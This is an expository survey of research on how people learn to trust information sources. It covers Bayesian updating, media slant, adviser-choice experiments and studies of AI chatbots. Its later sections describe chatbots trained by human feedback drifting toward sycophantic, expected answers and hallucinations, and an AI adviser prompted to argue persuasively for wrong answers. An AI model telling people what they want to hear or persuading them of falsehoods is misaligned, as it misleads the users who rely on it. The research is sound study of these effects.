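# How trust in a dominant information source is learned and entrenched

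## How trust in a source is learned from experience

Most of what people believe about the world comes from other people, either directly or through books, broadcasts and machines. Nobody can check all of it, so people have to decide whom to believe, and they do this partly from experience. For example, they return to a doctor whose diagnoses proved correct and stop reading a newspaper that got the local election wrong. Researchers in several fields have modeled this learning. In some models, the whole population comes to rely on the most accurate source available, while in others people settle on one source and keep paying attention to it regardless of its accuracy.

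A source is any person, outlet or system that people consult for answers, such as a neighbour, a newspaper or a search engine. Its accuracy is how closely its reports track the truth, usually measured as the share of its answers that are correct, though some models use the correlation between report and truth. Trust is a person's current estimate of that accuracy, which may be too high or too low. Reliance means acting on a source's answer, whether or not one trusts the source. A driver with no other map may follow a navigation app down a road she suspects is closed, and a patient may trust a specialist he never calls. Reputation is the trust in a source across its whole audience.

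A dominant source supplies a large share of what a population consults or believes. Dominance can result from good learning, as when people notice that one weather service forecasts better than the rest and come to rely on it. If a more accurate service opened, people who had chosen the first for its accuracy would switch. A source is entrenched if its dominance would survive the arrival of a more accurate rival. Lock-in is entrenchment that has become very hard or impossible to reverse, perhaps because the other services have closed and their forecasters have found other work.

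Audience figures alone don't show whether a source has earned its dominance or is entrenched, because the difference depends on whether people would switch to a better rival, which may not exist yet. Even the best available source can be entrenched, but this becomes apparent only when a better one appears and people don't switch.

### Trust from checked answers

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. A person starts with a prior, which spreads her confidence over the possibilities. She multiplies her confidence in each possibility by the probability of what she then observed if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives her posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

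Suppose a user knows that a new source is right either 60% or 80% of the time, but has no idea which. Each correct answer favours the 80% figure by 4 to 3, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. Each wrong answer favours the 60% figure by 2 to 1. These factors multiply, so after 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the odds are about 9,400 to 1 that the source is right 80% of the time.

Real users rarely have just two candidates in mind. Let the source's accuracy be any number *p* between 0 and 1, and let the user begin with a uniform belief, which treats all of those values as equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies her confidence in a given *p* by *p*, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − *p*. If she checks 100 answers and finds 80 correct, her confidence in each value is proportional to *p*⁸⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, and its average is her trust in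 the source:

(80 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 81/102 ≈ 0.79

After *k* correct answers out of *n*, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The uniform starting belief has the same effect as two earlier answers, one right and one wrong, so the estimate is slightly below the observed 80%.

As the checks accumulate, the two imaginary answers stop mattering, since 2 is a tiny fraction of a large *n*. By the law of large numbers, the observed share of correct answers settles on the source's true accuracy, just as the share of heads settles on one half for a fair coin. The user's uncertainty also shrinks. After 8 correct answers in 10, her trust is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 80 in 100, the standard deviation is 0.04, so she can be fairly confident that the true accuracy lies between 0.71 and 0.87. After 8,000 in 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.004.

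Differences in initial trust shrink in the same way. A trusting user whose prior has the weight of 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones starts with trust of 0.6, while a sceptic whose prior has the weight of 2 right and 8 wrong starts at 0.2. After both see the same 100 answers, 80 of them correct, their trust is 0.78 and 0.75. After 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, the gap is less than half a percentage point. The exception is a user who gives some level of reliability zero probability at the start, because no evidence can then persuade them of it.

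If a rival is right 90% of the time and the user also checks 100 of its answers, she will find about 90 correct, trust it at 0.89, and have good reason to switch. A long record doesn't protect the older source, because ten thousand further checks would make her estimate of its accuracy more precise but no higher. The rival would still need only about 100 checks to overtake it. In a population of such users, any dominant source would have reached that position by being accurate and would lose it to a more accurate one.

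### How closely people follow the benchmark

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of learning on 123 American adults. Participants imagined themselves as citizens of an alien planet with two types of policy, blue and green. On each round they saw how five experts at a news station had voted, moved a slider to show which policy they thought was better and how sure they were, and then saw the planet light up in the colour of the better policy. Each participant spent 28 rounds with each of four stations. Each expert had a 75% chance of endorsing the better policy at a helpful station, 50% at a random station and 25% at an "opposite" station. Experts at a slanted station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but endorsed green only 50% of the time when green was better.

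People did rather well. By the end, they followed the helpful station, trusted the random one only a little, and reversed the opposite station's advice. Reversing the advice works because, on a question with two options, a source that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right, provided the listener knows which it is.

When participants are shown the correct answers, the Bayesian model for this task uses the same beta arithmetic as above, but keeps two tallies per station, one for rounds when blue was better and one for rounds when green was. Fitted to the participants, it reproduced how strongly each of them followed each station, with a correlation of 0.92 between model and data. With nine adjustable parameters, the model could fit many patterns of behaviour, so the result shows that people's learning is compatible with Bayes' rule, not that they carry out the calculation.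 According to the fitted values, people began mildly trusting, expecting an expert at an unknown station to be right 60% of the time on average, where 50% would be neutral. They also showed no significant tendency to learn faster from a station's successes than from its failures.

Most participants missed the slant, though, perhaps because the two stations were almost equally accurate overall. Across both kinds of round, the slanted station's experts were right 70% of the time and the helpful station's 75%, so anyone keeping a single tally would hardly notice a difference. The simple benchmark assumes that all of a source's answers are equally likely to be right, so it misleads a user who checks a source on cooking and then relies on it for tax law. It also reacts slowly to decline. If a source is right 800 times in 1,000 and then only half the time over the next 100 answers, its trust under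 the benchmark is still 0.77.

### What the benchmark needs

Even for a source whose accuracy is constant, the happy result depends on four conditions.

Learning how much to trust a source depends on seeing the correct answers. Schulz and colleagues ran their task again with 111 other adults, replacing the lit-up planet with a second panel of five experts, the "Independent Council", which participants were told was helpful but sometimes wrong. Each council member was right 75% of the time, so the majority would have been right in about nine rounds out of ten. A Bayesian can still learn from such a panel by weighing both possible truths according to how strongly the council supports each, but learns less from each round. Participants went on giving real weight to the random station. They did worse than chance for the first half of their time with the opposite station, and after that they mostly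 learned to ignore its advice instead of inverting it. On average they did not correct for the slant at all. Even with a check that was right about nine times in ten, participants learned much less over 28 rounds than they would have from the correct answers.

The check must also be independent of the source. Suppose a source gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and a user looks up all 100 in a reference work whose editors copied 15 of those mistakes. She counts 95 correct answers, and her trust rises to 0.94. Further checking against the same work makes her surer of a figure near 0.95, when the truth is 0.80. Random noise in a check slows learning, but errors shared with the source lead the user to the wrong estimate.

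A user's estimate of a source improves only while she keeps getting answers from it, and the benchmark assumes that she gets answers from every source. A user who always picks the source that currently looks best will stay with one she trusts at 0.79 and never try a new one, which starts at 0.50 under a uniform belief, even if the new one is right 90% of the time. Consulting a source that does not look best, in order to learn about it, is called exploration. The immediate answer may well be worse, and the benefit comes only later.

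Finally, people have to judge a source from evidence rather than from each other's behaviour. If ten users each check 100 different answers and compare notes, the group has 1,000 checks. If one user checks 100 answers and the other nine copy her choice, the group has only 100. The source is equally popular in both cases, so an eleventh person who treats its popularity as proof cannot tell how many checks support it.

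When trust goes wrong, as when people drop a good source after a bad start or follow a crowd, at least one of these conditions is not met.

### Verified accuracy and agreement

So far we have assumed that the user learns from verified feedback, meaning she finds out the correct answer from something that does not depend on the source. Often she can't, for example because a forecast is for next year or a medical question is too hard to look up. But she can always notice whether the source agrees with her own judgement, meaning what she would conclude without it. Agreement can feel the same as verified accuracy, since both feel like a small confirmation. But agreement is only as good a guide as the judgement behind it. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will agree with a source half the time, whether the source is excellent or useless.

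Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to that one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. The researchers chose hard questions with two options each; 90 students averaged 47% correct in a preliminary test, slightly worse than guessing. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

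People had only four conversations, and they might have recognized the bad assistant after more. The experiment is also consistent with Schulz and colleagues' finding that people start out mildly trusting. People tended to rely heavily on the assistants from the first conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A bad record reduced trust more than a good one increased it, and people without verified feedback had no record to judge by.

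In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, about four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI put the number of active ChatGPT users worldwide at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

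## Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

A reader who can't look up the right answer can still compare a source's answer with her own. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, worked out what a Bayesian should conclude from that comparison. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely may become slightly less sure of her view, but she will also suspect that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement.

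A simplified case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, L and R, and the reader is 80% sure of R. She consults a new source, which she thinks is equally likely to be perfect or to answer by coin toss. She expects a perfect source to report R with probability 0.8, her own confidence in R, and a coin-tosser to report R with probability 0.5. If the source reports R, the odds that it is perfect are 0.8 to 0.5, a probability of about 0.62. If it reports L, the odds are 0.2 to 0.5, a probability of about 0.29.

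The L report also cuts the reader's confidence in R from 80% to 57%, so she isn't stubbornly dismissing it. She revises her beliefs about the question and the source together, as Bayes' rule requires. For this reason, Gentzkow and Shapiro are wary of assuming that people who prefer agreeable news always do so because they like hearing that they are right. In a survey they cite, nearly 30% of self-described conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals, and the pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. People who wanted only the truth could give the same answers.

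Agreement is a good test of a source if the reader's confidence is justified. Suppose she is 80% sure of her answer to each of 50 questions and gets about 40 right. A perfect source will agree with her about 40 times, and she will put the odds at about 15,000 to 1 that it is perfect rather than answering by coin toss. But if she is overconfident and gets only about 30 right, the same source will agree with her only about 30 times, and she will put the odds at about 68 to 1 that its answers are coin tosses.

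When answers lie on a scale, a reader can also judge a report by how far it is from her own view. Suppose she expects inflation of 3%, give or take a point, and knows that half of all forecasters typically miss by half a point and the other half by three points. A forecast of 5% raises her estimate to about 3.8%, but a forecast of 7% raises it only to about 3.4%, because she decides that it almost certainly came from a poor forecaster. *Optimal Echo Chambers* (Martinez and Tenev, 2020) showed that a reader with limited attention can do best by ignoring reports far from her own expectation, and that forcing a wider range of views on her can make her beliefs less accurate. This argument relies on poor sources making large, scattered errors, so ignoring distant reports won't protect her from poor sources whose errors fall close to what she already believes.

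### Why sources slant towards their readers

Editors who know how readers judge them have a reason to make that second kind of error. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, a source is either high-quality, and always knows and reports the truth, or ordinary, with information that is usually right. The editor of an ordinary source sees what the evidence suggests and then decides what to print. Readers want only the truth, and they will pay more later for a source they think is high-quality. The editor wants only profit, so she wants readers to think that her source is high-quality.

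Suppose readers are 80% sure of R and the ordinary editor's information is right 90% of the time. Readers expect a high-quality source to report R with probability 0.8. They expect an honest ordinary source to do so slightly less often:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A report of R is therefore a slightly better sign of quality than a report of L, and an editor whose evidence points to L is tempted to print R. If ordinary editors always printed R, only high-quality sources would ever report L, so an L report would prove high quality and ordinary editors would be tempted to print L instead. In equilibrium, both reports are equally good for the source's reputation, which happens when the ordinary source also reports R with probability 0.8. To raise that probability from 0.74 to 0.8, the editor has to report R for about 23% of her L findings.

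Most of the damage occurs when the readers are wrong. If R is true, as the readers believe, the slanted source is right 92% of the time, slightly more often than an honest one. If L is true, it is right only 69% of the time, compared with 90% for an honest source.

Slanting the news doesn't improve the editor's reputation, because readers allow for the slant, and in equilibrium neither report changes their trust. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that if high-quality sources are rare, honest reporting would make the source better off and its readers no worse off. But readers can't see the editor's evidence, so she can't prove she is keeping a promise to be honest. The slant grows as readers become surer of their views and shrinks as the source's information improves.

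### How exposure and competition reduce the slant

An editor who prints R against her own evidence takes a risk if readers may later learn the truth, because a report that turns out to be wrong proves that the source isn't high-quality. The slant falls as the chance of exposure rises. Once that chance is high enough, even if exposure isn't certain, the editor does best to print the answer she believes.

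Weather forecasts are a natural test of this effect because everyone finds out the next day whether it rained. When American forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. However, people also plan around the weather, so they may demand accurate forecasts for that reason. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore turned to sports, where readers have strong hopes and usually little money at stake. They examined football predictions by *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000. The editors picked the New York Giants more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often, allowing for the betting odds. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two teams and one newspaper.

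Competing news outlets can also expose errors. In the model, one outlet gets a scoop and its rivals later learn the truth. If the rivals have different owners, each protects its own reputation by reporting the truth. With more rivals, a reader is more likely to see the correction, and the first outlet slants its story less. If one company owns all the outlets and they share a reputation, they confirm each other's stories, and adding more outlets changes nothing.

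The outcome is less certain if readers disagree to begin with. Two outlets may divide the market, each slanting towards its own camp. Or both may be honest, because an outlet with equal numbers of readers from each camp would lose as much with one camp by slanting as it gained with the other. In a later survey of this research, *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) concluded that competition usually reduces slant that owners impose for their own ends, but can increase slant that readers want.

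### How a small bias in the reader can favour a slanted source

In these models, the slant comes from editors. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, showed that a slight bias in readers' own judgement can be enough for them to come to prefer a slanted source, even if no editor is trying to please them.

Their reader faces a long series of questions, such as how well masks stop infection or how much fraud took place in an election. Each has a true answer, which she never learns, and a politically convenient answer, the one that conservatives, say, would like to be true. In the main case, the convenient answer is unrelated to the truth. She forms her own view on each question and then sees a source's report.

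The model defines accuracy and bias as correlations, where a correlation is 1 if two quantities move in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. The source's accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and the convenient answer. The reader's own judgement has an accuracy, *a*, and a bias, *b*, defined in the same way. She knows *a*, but she is wrongly certain that *b* is zero.

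She can't observe α, because she never learns the truth, but she can observe how closely the source's reports follow her own views. There are two reasons why they might. Both may be tracking the truth, or both may lean the same way. If their remaining errors are independent, the correlation between her views and the reports is

*a*α + *b*β

Since she thinks that her own bias is zero, she attributes all of this to the truth. She divides it by *a* to work out how accurate the source must be, and her trust settles at

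(*a*α + *b*β) / *a* = α + *b*β/*a*

The first term is the source's real accuracy. The second is a bonus if the source shares her lean, or a penalty if it leans the other way.

A reader with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 is choosing between two sources. The slanted source has an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 in her direction, and the neutral source has an accuracy of 0.65. The slanted source's reports correlate with her views at 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.14, and the neutral source's at 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. Dividing by 0.2 puts her trust in the slanted source at 0.70 and in the neutral one at 0.65, so she follows the slanted source.

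This mistake makes her estimates much less accurate. If she relied on the neutral source, her average squared error would be 42% lower than with no source at all. With the slanted source, it is only 7% lower. The slanted source is also entrenched. Although its accuracy is only 0.4, a neutral rival would need an accuracy above 0.70 to displace it.

The reader's weak judgement does much of the harm. Here is her trust in the same two sources if her bias stays at 0.1 and her own accuracy varies:

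| Accuracy of her own judgement (*a*) | Trust in the slanted source | Trust in the neutral source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A reader with weak judgement knows that even a perfect source would agree with her only slightly. At *a* = 0.2, the correlation would be 0.2, so each extra 0.01 of correlation adds 0.05 to her trust. At *a* = 0.8, it adds about 0.01. The shared lean adds the same 0.06 to the correlation in both cases, but it raises trust four times as much when *a* = 0.2. The people who most need a good source are therefore the most likely to choose a slanted one, and anything that weakens their judgement further, such as losing a skill through disuse, makes the problem worse.

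Gentzkow and colleagues also considered a reader who isn't sure how good her own judgement is. Her views may match the reports and the convenient answers more closely than her true accuracy could explain. Since she rules out bias, she concludes that she is a better judge than she thought. In this version of the model, biased readers can become overconfident but never underconfident.

### Shared and opposed biases

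The formula also implies that if all readers lean the same way, they all give the bonus to the same sources. The paper concentrates on readers with opposed biases and does not include this result. If every reader has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, for example, they all pick the slanted source over the neutral one. The slanted source becomes dominant, and no reader switches to a somewhat better neutral rival.

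Suppose half the readers lean the other way, with *b* = −0.1. Their trust in the slanted source is only 0.10, so they choose the neutral one, or a source with the opposite slant if there is one. The audience splits, and no single source dominates.

A shared bias is therefore harder to notice than opposed ones. When biases are opposed, each camp complains about the other's favourite source, so everyone at least knows there is a dispute. In a country at war, where nearly everyone overrates their own army's progress, the most trusted newspaper might overrate it too, and few readers would notice.

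News in the United States resembles the opposed case. In a Pew survey of 30 news sources, *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* were the only two that supporters of both parties were more likely to trust than distrust (Bauder, *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*). YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025*, a poll about 52 sources, also found common ground on financial news. Both models could explain this exception. Markets soon reveal who was right about a company's earnings, and party loyalty may have less influence on people's views of those earnings.

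### Why seeing more sources may not help

Reading more varied news does not necessarily correct a reader's bias. Gentzkow and colleagues examined readers who see every source on every question. Such a reader finds the blend of reports that best matches her own views, so the blend is biased in the same direction as she is.

Suppose there are three sources and slant is their only kind of error. One is perfectly accurate, and the other two have strong opposite biases of 0.9 and −0.9. Readers have *a* = 0.2 as before, and half lean one way (*b* = 0.1) and half the other (*b* = −0.1). If they can follow only one source, they all choose the accurate one and agree. If they see all three, each camp also gives some weight to reports from the source biased its way, and disagreement rises from 0 to 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

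With milder biases of 0.6 and −0.6, seeing more sources does reduce disagreement. Readers who can follow only one source choose the slanted source on their own side, and disagreement is about 0.35. Disagreement falls to 0.2 if they see all three. In both cases, people who read more widely end up with the blend that suits their own bias, so whether wider reading is an improvement depends on what they were reading before.

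More competition doesn't necessarily help either. In an extension of the model, a monopolist with equal numbers of readers on each side does best by being accurate and neutral. When many outlets can enter the market, some choose the slant that one side trusts most, and disagreement grows. Gentzkow and Shapiro reached the opposite conclusion because readers in their model could learn the truth from rival outlets. If readers never learn the truth, they may disagree with a rival's correction as they would with any other report.

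### What the result depends on

The trust formula assumes that readers never learn the truth. If they could verify the answers to a fair sample of questions, a source would gain no extra trust by sharing their lean. The formula therefore suits subjects such as the long-run effects of a tax better than the weather.

It also describes where trust ends up after an unlimited number of questions, and weak judgement makes learning very slow. After 100 questions, a reader with *a* = 0.2 would know the correlation between her views and the reports only to within about 0.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives an uncertainty of 0.5 in her trust, which is too large for her estimate to be of much use. After 10,000 questions, the uncertainty would still be about 0.05, as large as the gap between the two sources in the example. For most of her life, luck and first impressions would affect which source she preferred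 more than the difference between them would.

The reader must also be certain, or nearly certain, that she is unbiased. This assumption has some support, since psychologists have often found that people overlook or underestimate their own biases. Gentzkow and colleagues showed that even a reader who assumes she has a small fixed bias trusts a source more the further it leans her way.

She can't avoid the problem by doubting everything, either. Without a yardstick she takes to be unbiased, she could never rule out that a given source is perfectly right, perfectly wrong or unrelated to the truth. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that the yardstick could be her mother, the Bible, scientists or a news outlet she has great faith in from the start, rather than her own reasoning. If most people used the same dominant source as their yardstick, they would judge every rival by its agreement with that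 source, and a rival could gain trust by making the same mistakes.

### Disagreement without bias

Even unbiased people can fail to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, considered two people who see the same endless stream of evidence and apply Bayes' rule correctly. In the standard theory, their beliefs eventually merge, on the assumption that both know how to interpret the evidence. For example, they might know that 70% of published trials will be positive if a drug works, and 30% if it doesn't.

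Suppose instead that they are slightly unsure of those figures, and that over the years the share of positive trials settles at 60%. The first person thinks a 60% share is four times as likely if the drug works as if it is useless, because some trials are too small to detect an effect. The second thinks it is four times as likely if the drug is useless, because companies don't publish their failed trials. If both started with even odds, the first ends up 80% sure that the drug works and the second 20% sure. More trials won't bring them closer to agreement, because both already know the share precisely and it won't change.

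Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, however small people's doubts about the evidence, there are cases in which both people are almost certain that they will end up with very different beliefs. Each expects to learn the truth herself, but the other person may misread the evidence that she expects to see.

Whether this happens depends on how people treat surprises. If they think shares far from the expected one are extremely unlikely, as under a normal distribution, small doubts do little harm. If they think such shares are more likely than that, the disagreement can last. Two people may also agree closely for a long time before they start to disagree, because the first observations give only a rough picture and the fine details on which they differ matter later.

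In the earlier example with verified feedback, a trusting user and a sceptic came to agree because they saw which answers were correct, but the two people here learn only how often each kind of report appears. Even if everyone followed the same dominant source, they could therefore keep disagreeing about what its reports meant. Unlike the theory of biased readers, this theory doesn't predict that people will trust slanted sources more, and the direction of their disagreement depends on their initial beliefs.

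### Choosing between two plausible answers

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the editor profits from her readers' opinion of her source. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who has to choose between two speakers who care only about being chosen. One is an expert who knows the answer, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. The judge has a rough idea of the answer and wants to pick the expert.

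Suppose the correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the judge's own estimate is off by at most 0.5. Both speakers answer at the same time. If the expert is truthful and only one speaker's answer is within 0.5 of the judge's estimate, that answer must be the expert's. If both answers are within 0.5, the judge has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose she tosses a coin in such cases. The quack should then give a safe answer, because an answer of 0 has a 50% chance of seeming plausible to her, while an answer of 1 has only a 25% chance. As in the newspaper model, this pulls answers towards the audience's expectations. But the judge can remove this pull by favouring the less expected answer when both are plausible. Under one such rule, she would choose an answer at the very end of the scale about 83% of the time. The quack then does equally well with any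 answer, and the expert does best by telling the truth. The judge identifies the expert with certainty 58% of the time and picks the quack about 21% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic proved that no other procedure would let her pick the expert more often, even if she could commit to its rules in advance.

Their main application is to AI chatbots. Developers often show human evaluators two answers to the same question and train the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones the evaluators choose, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here the expert is a system with access to the documents or data needed to answer the question, and the quack is a system that lacks them but still produces a plausible answer. If the expert reports truthfully, all the hallucinations, or made-up answers, come from the quack.

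The form of those hallucinations depends on how evaluators reward answers. If two equally plausible answers always earn the same reward, training favours safe answers that evaluators already expect. Hörner and Onuchic treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. If evaluators favour the less expected of two plausible answers, training no longer pushes chatbots towards sycophancy.

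This outcome is the best of many possible ones. In another, both speakers give answers unrelated to the truth and the judge picks at random. Evaluators who can't tell which answer is better have no reason to choose the surprising one, and experiments on sycophancy, covered in the next section, suggest that they often prefer answers that match their own views.

The model also suggests that background knowledge can matter more than agreement. If the judge's estimate were off by at most 0.25 instead of 0.5, she would identify the expert with certainty 77% of the time instead of 58%. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, asked 15,000 Americans to distinguish true stories about major political events from fake ones. When shown one of each, 47% confidently chose the true story, 3% confidently chose the fake one and the rest were unsure. Hörner and Onuchic point out that whether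 a story suited people's politics mattered much less than their socioeconomic background, in some comparisons by a factor of about ten. This is evidence against agreement being the main reason people believe false news, although judging a single story is different from building trust in an outlet over years.

A good reputation makes the quack harder to catch. Suppose the judge's estimate is again off by at most 0.5, and she starts out 60% sure that the first speaker is the expert. If he is the quack, he avoids extremes by answering between about −0.67 and 0.67, while a quack with the weaker reputation uses the whole scale. Hörner and Onuchic therefore predict that when chatbots lack the necessary information, a trusted one will make safer, more expected errors than a less trusted one. If a speaker's reputation is strong enough, his rival's answer hardly matters. When the judge's estimate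 is off by at most 0.25 and she thinks one speaker is at least twice as likely as the other to be the expert, she chooses him whenever his answer is plausible, even if his rival's is too.

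## How people judge advisers when correct answers are not shown

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a source by its agreement with them, and whether doing so leads them to accurate sources. Most of these experiments use a judge-adviser design. A participant, the judge, answers a question and states how confident she is. She then sees an adviser's answer and answers again. Researchers measure her reliance on the adviser by how much her answer shifts, and can measure her trust separately by asking her to rate the adviser. The adviser is usually a computer program, so researchers can set how often it is right and how often it agrees with her.

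### Weighing agreement by confidence

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on questions with two options. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

An adviser who is right 60% of the time agrees with her 54% of the time. If she treated these agreement rates as accuracy rates, she would underrate both advisers but still rank them correctly.

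*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposed that people improve on this rule by considering their own confidence. If a judge is 95% sure of her answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong and she should trust it less. If she was guessing, the disagreement is no evidence either way. On questions she gets right 90% of the time, the better of two advisers agrees with her 74% of the time and the worse one 58%, but both agree with her half the time on questions where she is guessing.

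The rule works only if she tends to be more confident when she is right, and if the adviser's mistakes are independent of hers.

### Judging advisers on a dot-counting task

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. The computer adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others were not told whether individual answers were correct.

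In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people each met four advisers 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their mistakes were independent of the participant's. One adviser in each pair sounded sure only when it was right. Even without feedback, people were influenced more by the accurate advisers, and more by those whose confidence was a good sign of whether they were right. People's ratings of the advisers' competence showed the same pattern, but the differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The researchers found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

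The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied agreement and accuracy separately. Two advisers were again right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The less accurate, more agreeable adviser agreed with about 79% of the participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones. The more accurate, less agreeable adviser also agreed with about 79% of the right answers, but only 17% of the wrong ones.

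Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy made no detectable difference to the ratings. Accuracy did affect how far participants shifted their answers, but less than agreement did. With feedback, the ratings mainly followed accuracy, but agreement still raised them somewhat.

The third experiment tested the role of confidence with 48 people. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, one adviser agreed more often if she was confident, one agreed more often if she was hesitant, and one agreed equally often in both cases. With feedback, people rated the adviser who agreed more with their hesitant answers above the one who agreed more with their confident answers, which makes sense because confirmation is more useful to someone who is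 unsure. Without feedback, they gave their highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more with their confident answers, as the hypothesis predicts.

However, that adviser was reliably ahead only of the one who made no distinction. The adviser who backed hesitant answers came second, but under the hypothesis it should have come last. The evidence that people use agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they weight it by confidence.

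Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated populations whose members advise each other. When members made independent errors and trusted advisers who agreed with them, they came to trust accurate advisers more, even without feedback. This effect was weaker for members who were bad at the task. The researchers then created two equally accurate groups, one biased towards answer A and the other towards B. Without feedback, members came to trust their own group more. If they also chose advisers based on trust, they mostly asked members who shared their bias, and the bias persisted or grew. It faded when they picked advisers at random or received regular feedback.

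### Choosing whom to ask

The simulated people consulted the advisers they trusted because the researchers programmed them to. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested whether real people do the same, in nine experiments with 360 participants. Each participant worked with two advisers in turn, then chose between them on a further series of questions. Some judged dots without feedback. Others answered questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, such as the first four-minute mile, with or without feedback. This is how often, on average, they chose the first adviser named in each row:

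| Choice of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeable or less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate or agreeable | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

\* Not reliably different from an even split.

With feedback, people chose accurate advisers by a wide margin. Without it, they preferred a more agreeable adviser to a less agreeable one. The bottom row shows that, in the dots version, people without feedback had no preference on average between the accurate adviser and the agreeable one, which endorsed 80% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected them to choose the agreeable adviser. Some participants always did, while others chose the accurate adviser every time.

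Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that strong preferences in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Or perhaps some people became suspicious of an adviser that agreed with them even when they were guessing. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, raises the possibility that people simply like agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate. That would explain why people preferred agreeable advisers to disagreeable ones but not to accurate ones.

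There is a simpler explanation for why people couldn't pick out the more accurate adviser in the dates task without feedback. They got only 59% of their own answers right, so the two advisers' rates of agreement with them differed by just 4 percentage points. They also saw only 15 answers from each adviser, and with so few, luck typically shifts the difference by about 18 points. In the dots task, the difference was 8 points and people saw 60 answers from each adviser, which reduces the effect of luck to about 9 points. As in the theory of biased readers, people with weak judgement learn very slowly from agreement.

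### Conversations with AI advisers

The advisers in these experiments gave verdicts without reasons, whereas AI assistants can argue. Jones and colleagues studied such arguments in four preregistered experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The experiment described earlier was the third. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then had five conversations of up to five minutes each with an adviser. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants had a human adviser instead. The researchers instructed the AI to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

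This table shows how often the adviser won the participant over in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four:

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
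| 4, AI advisers | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisers | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Only people who received feedback responded reliably to the AI adviser's record. Without feedback, even the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could be due to chance.

The choice of questions helps to explain why. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. The adviser agreed with her on two of the four whatever its record, even if it was always right or always wrong. Her confidence did not help either, because she was also sure of her wrong answers. She therefore could not have used simple agreement or Pescetelli and Yeung's rule to tell which adviser she had.

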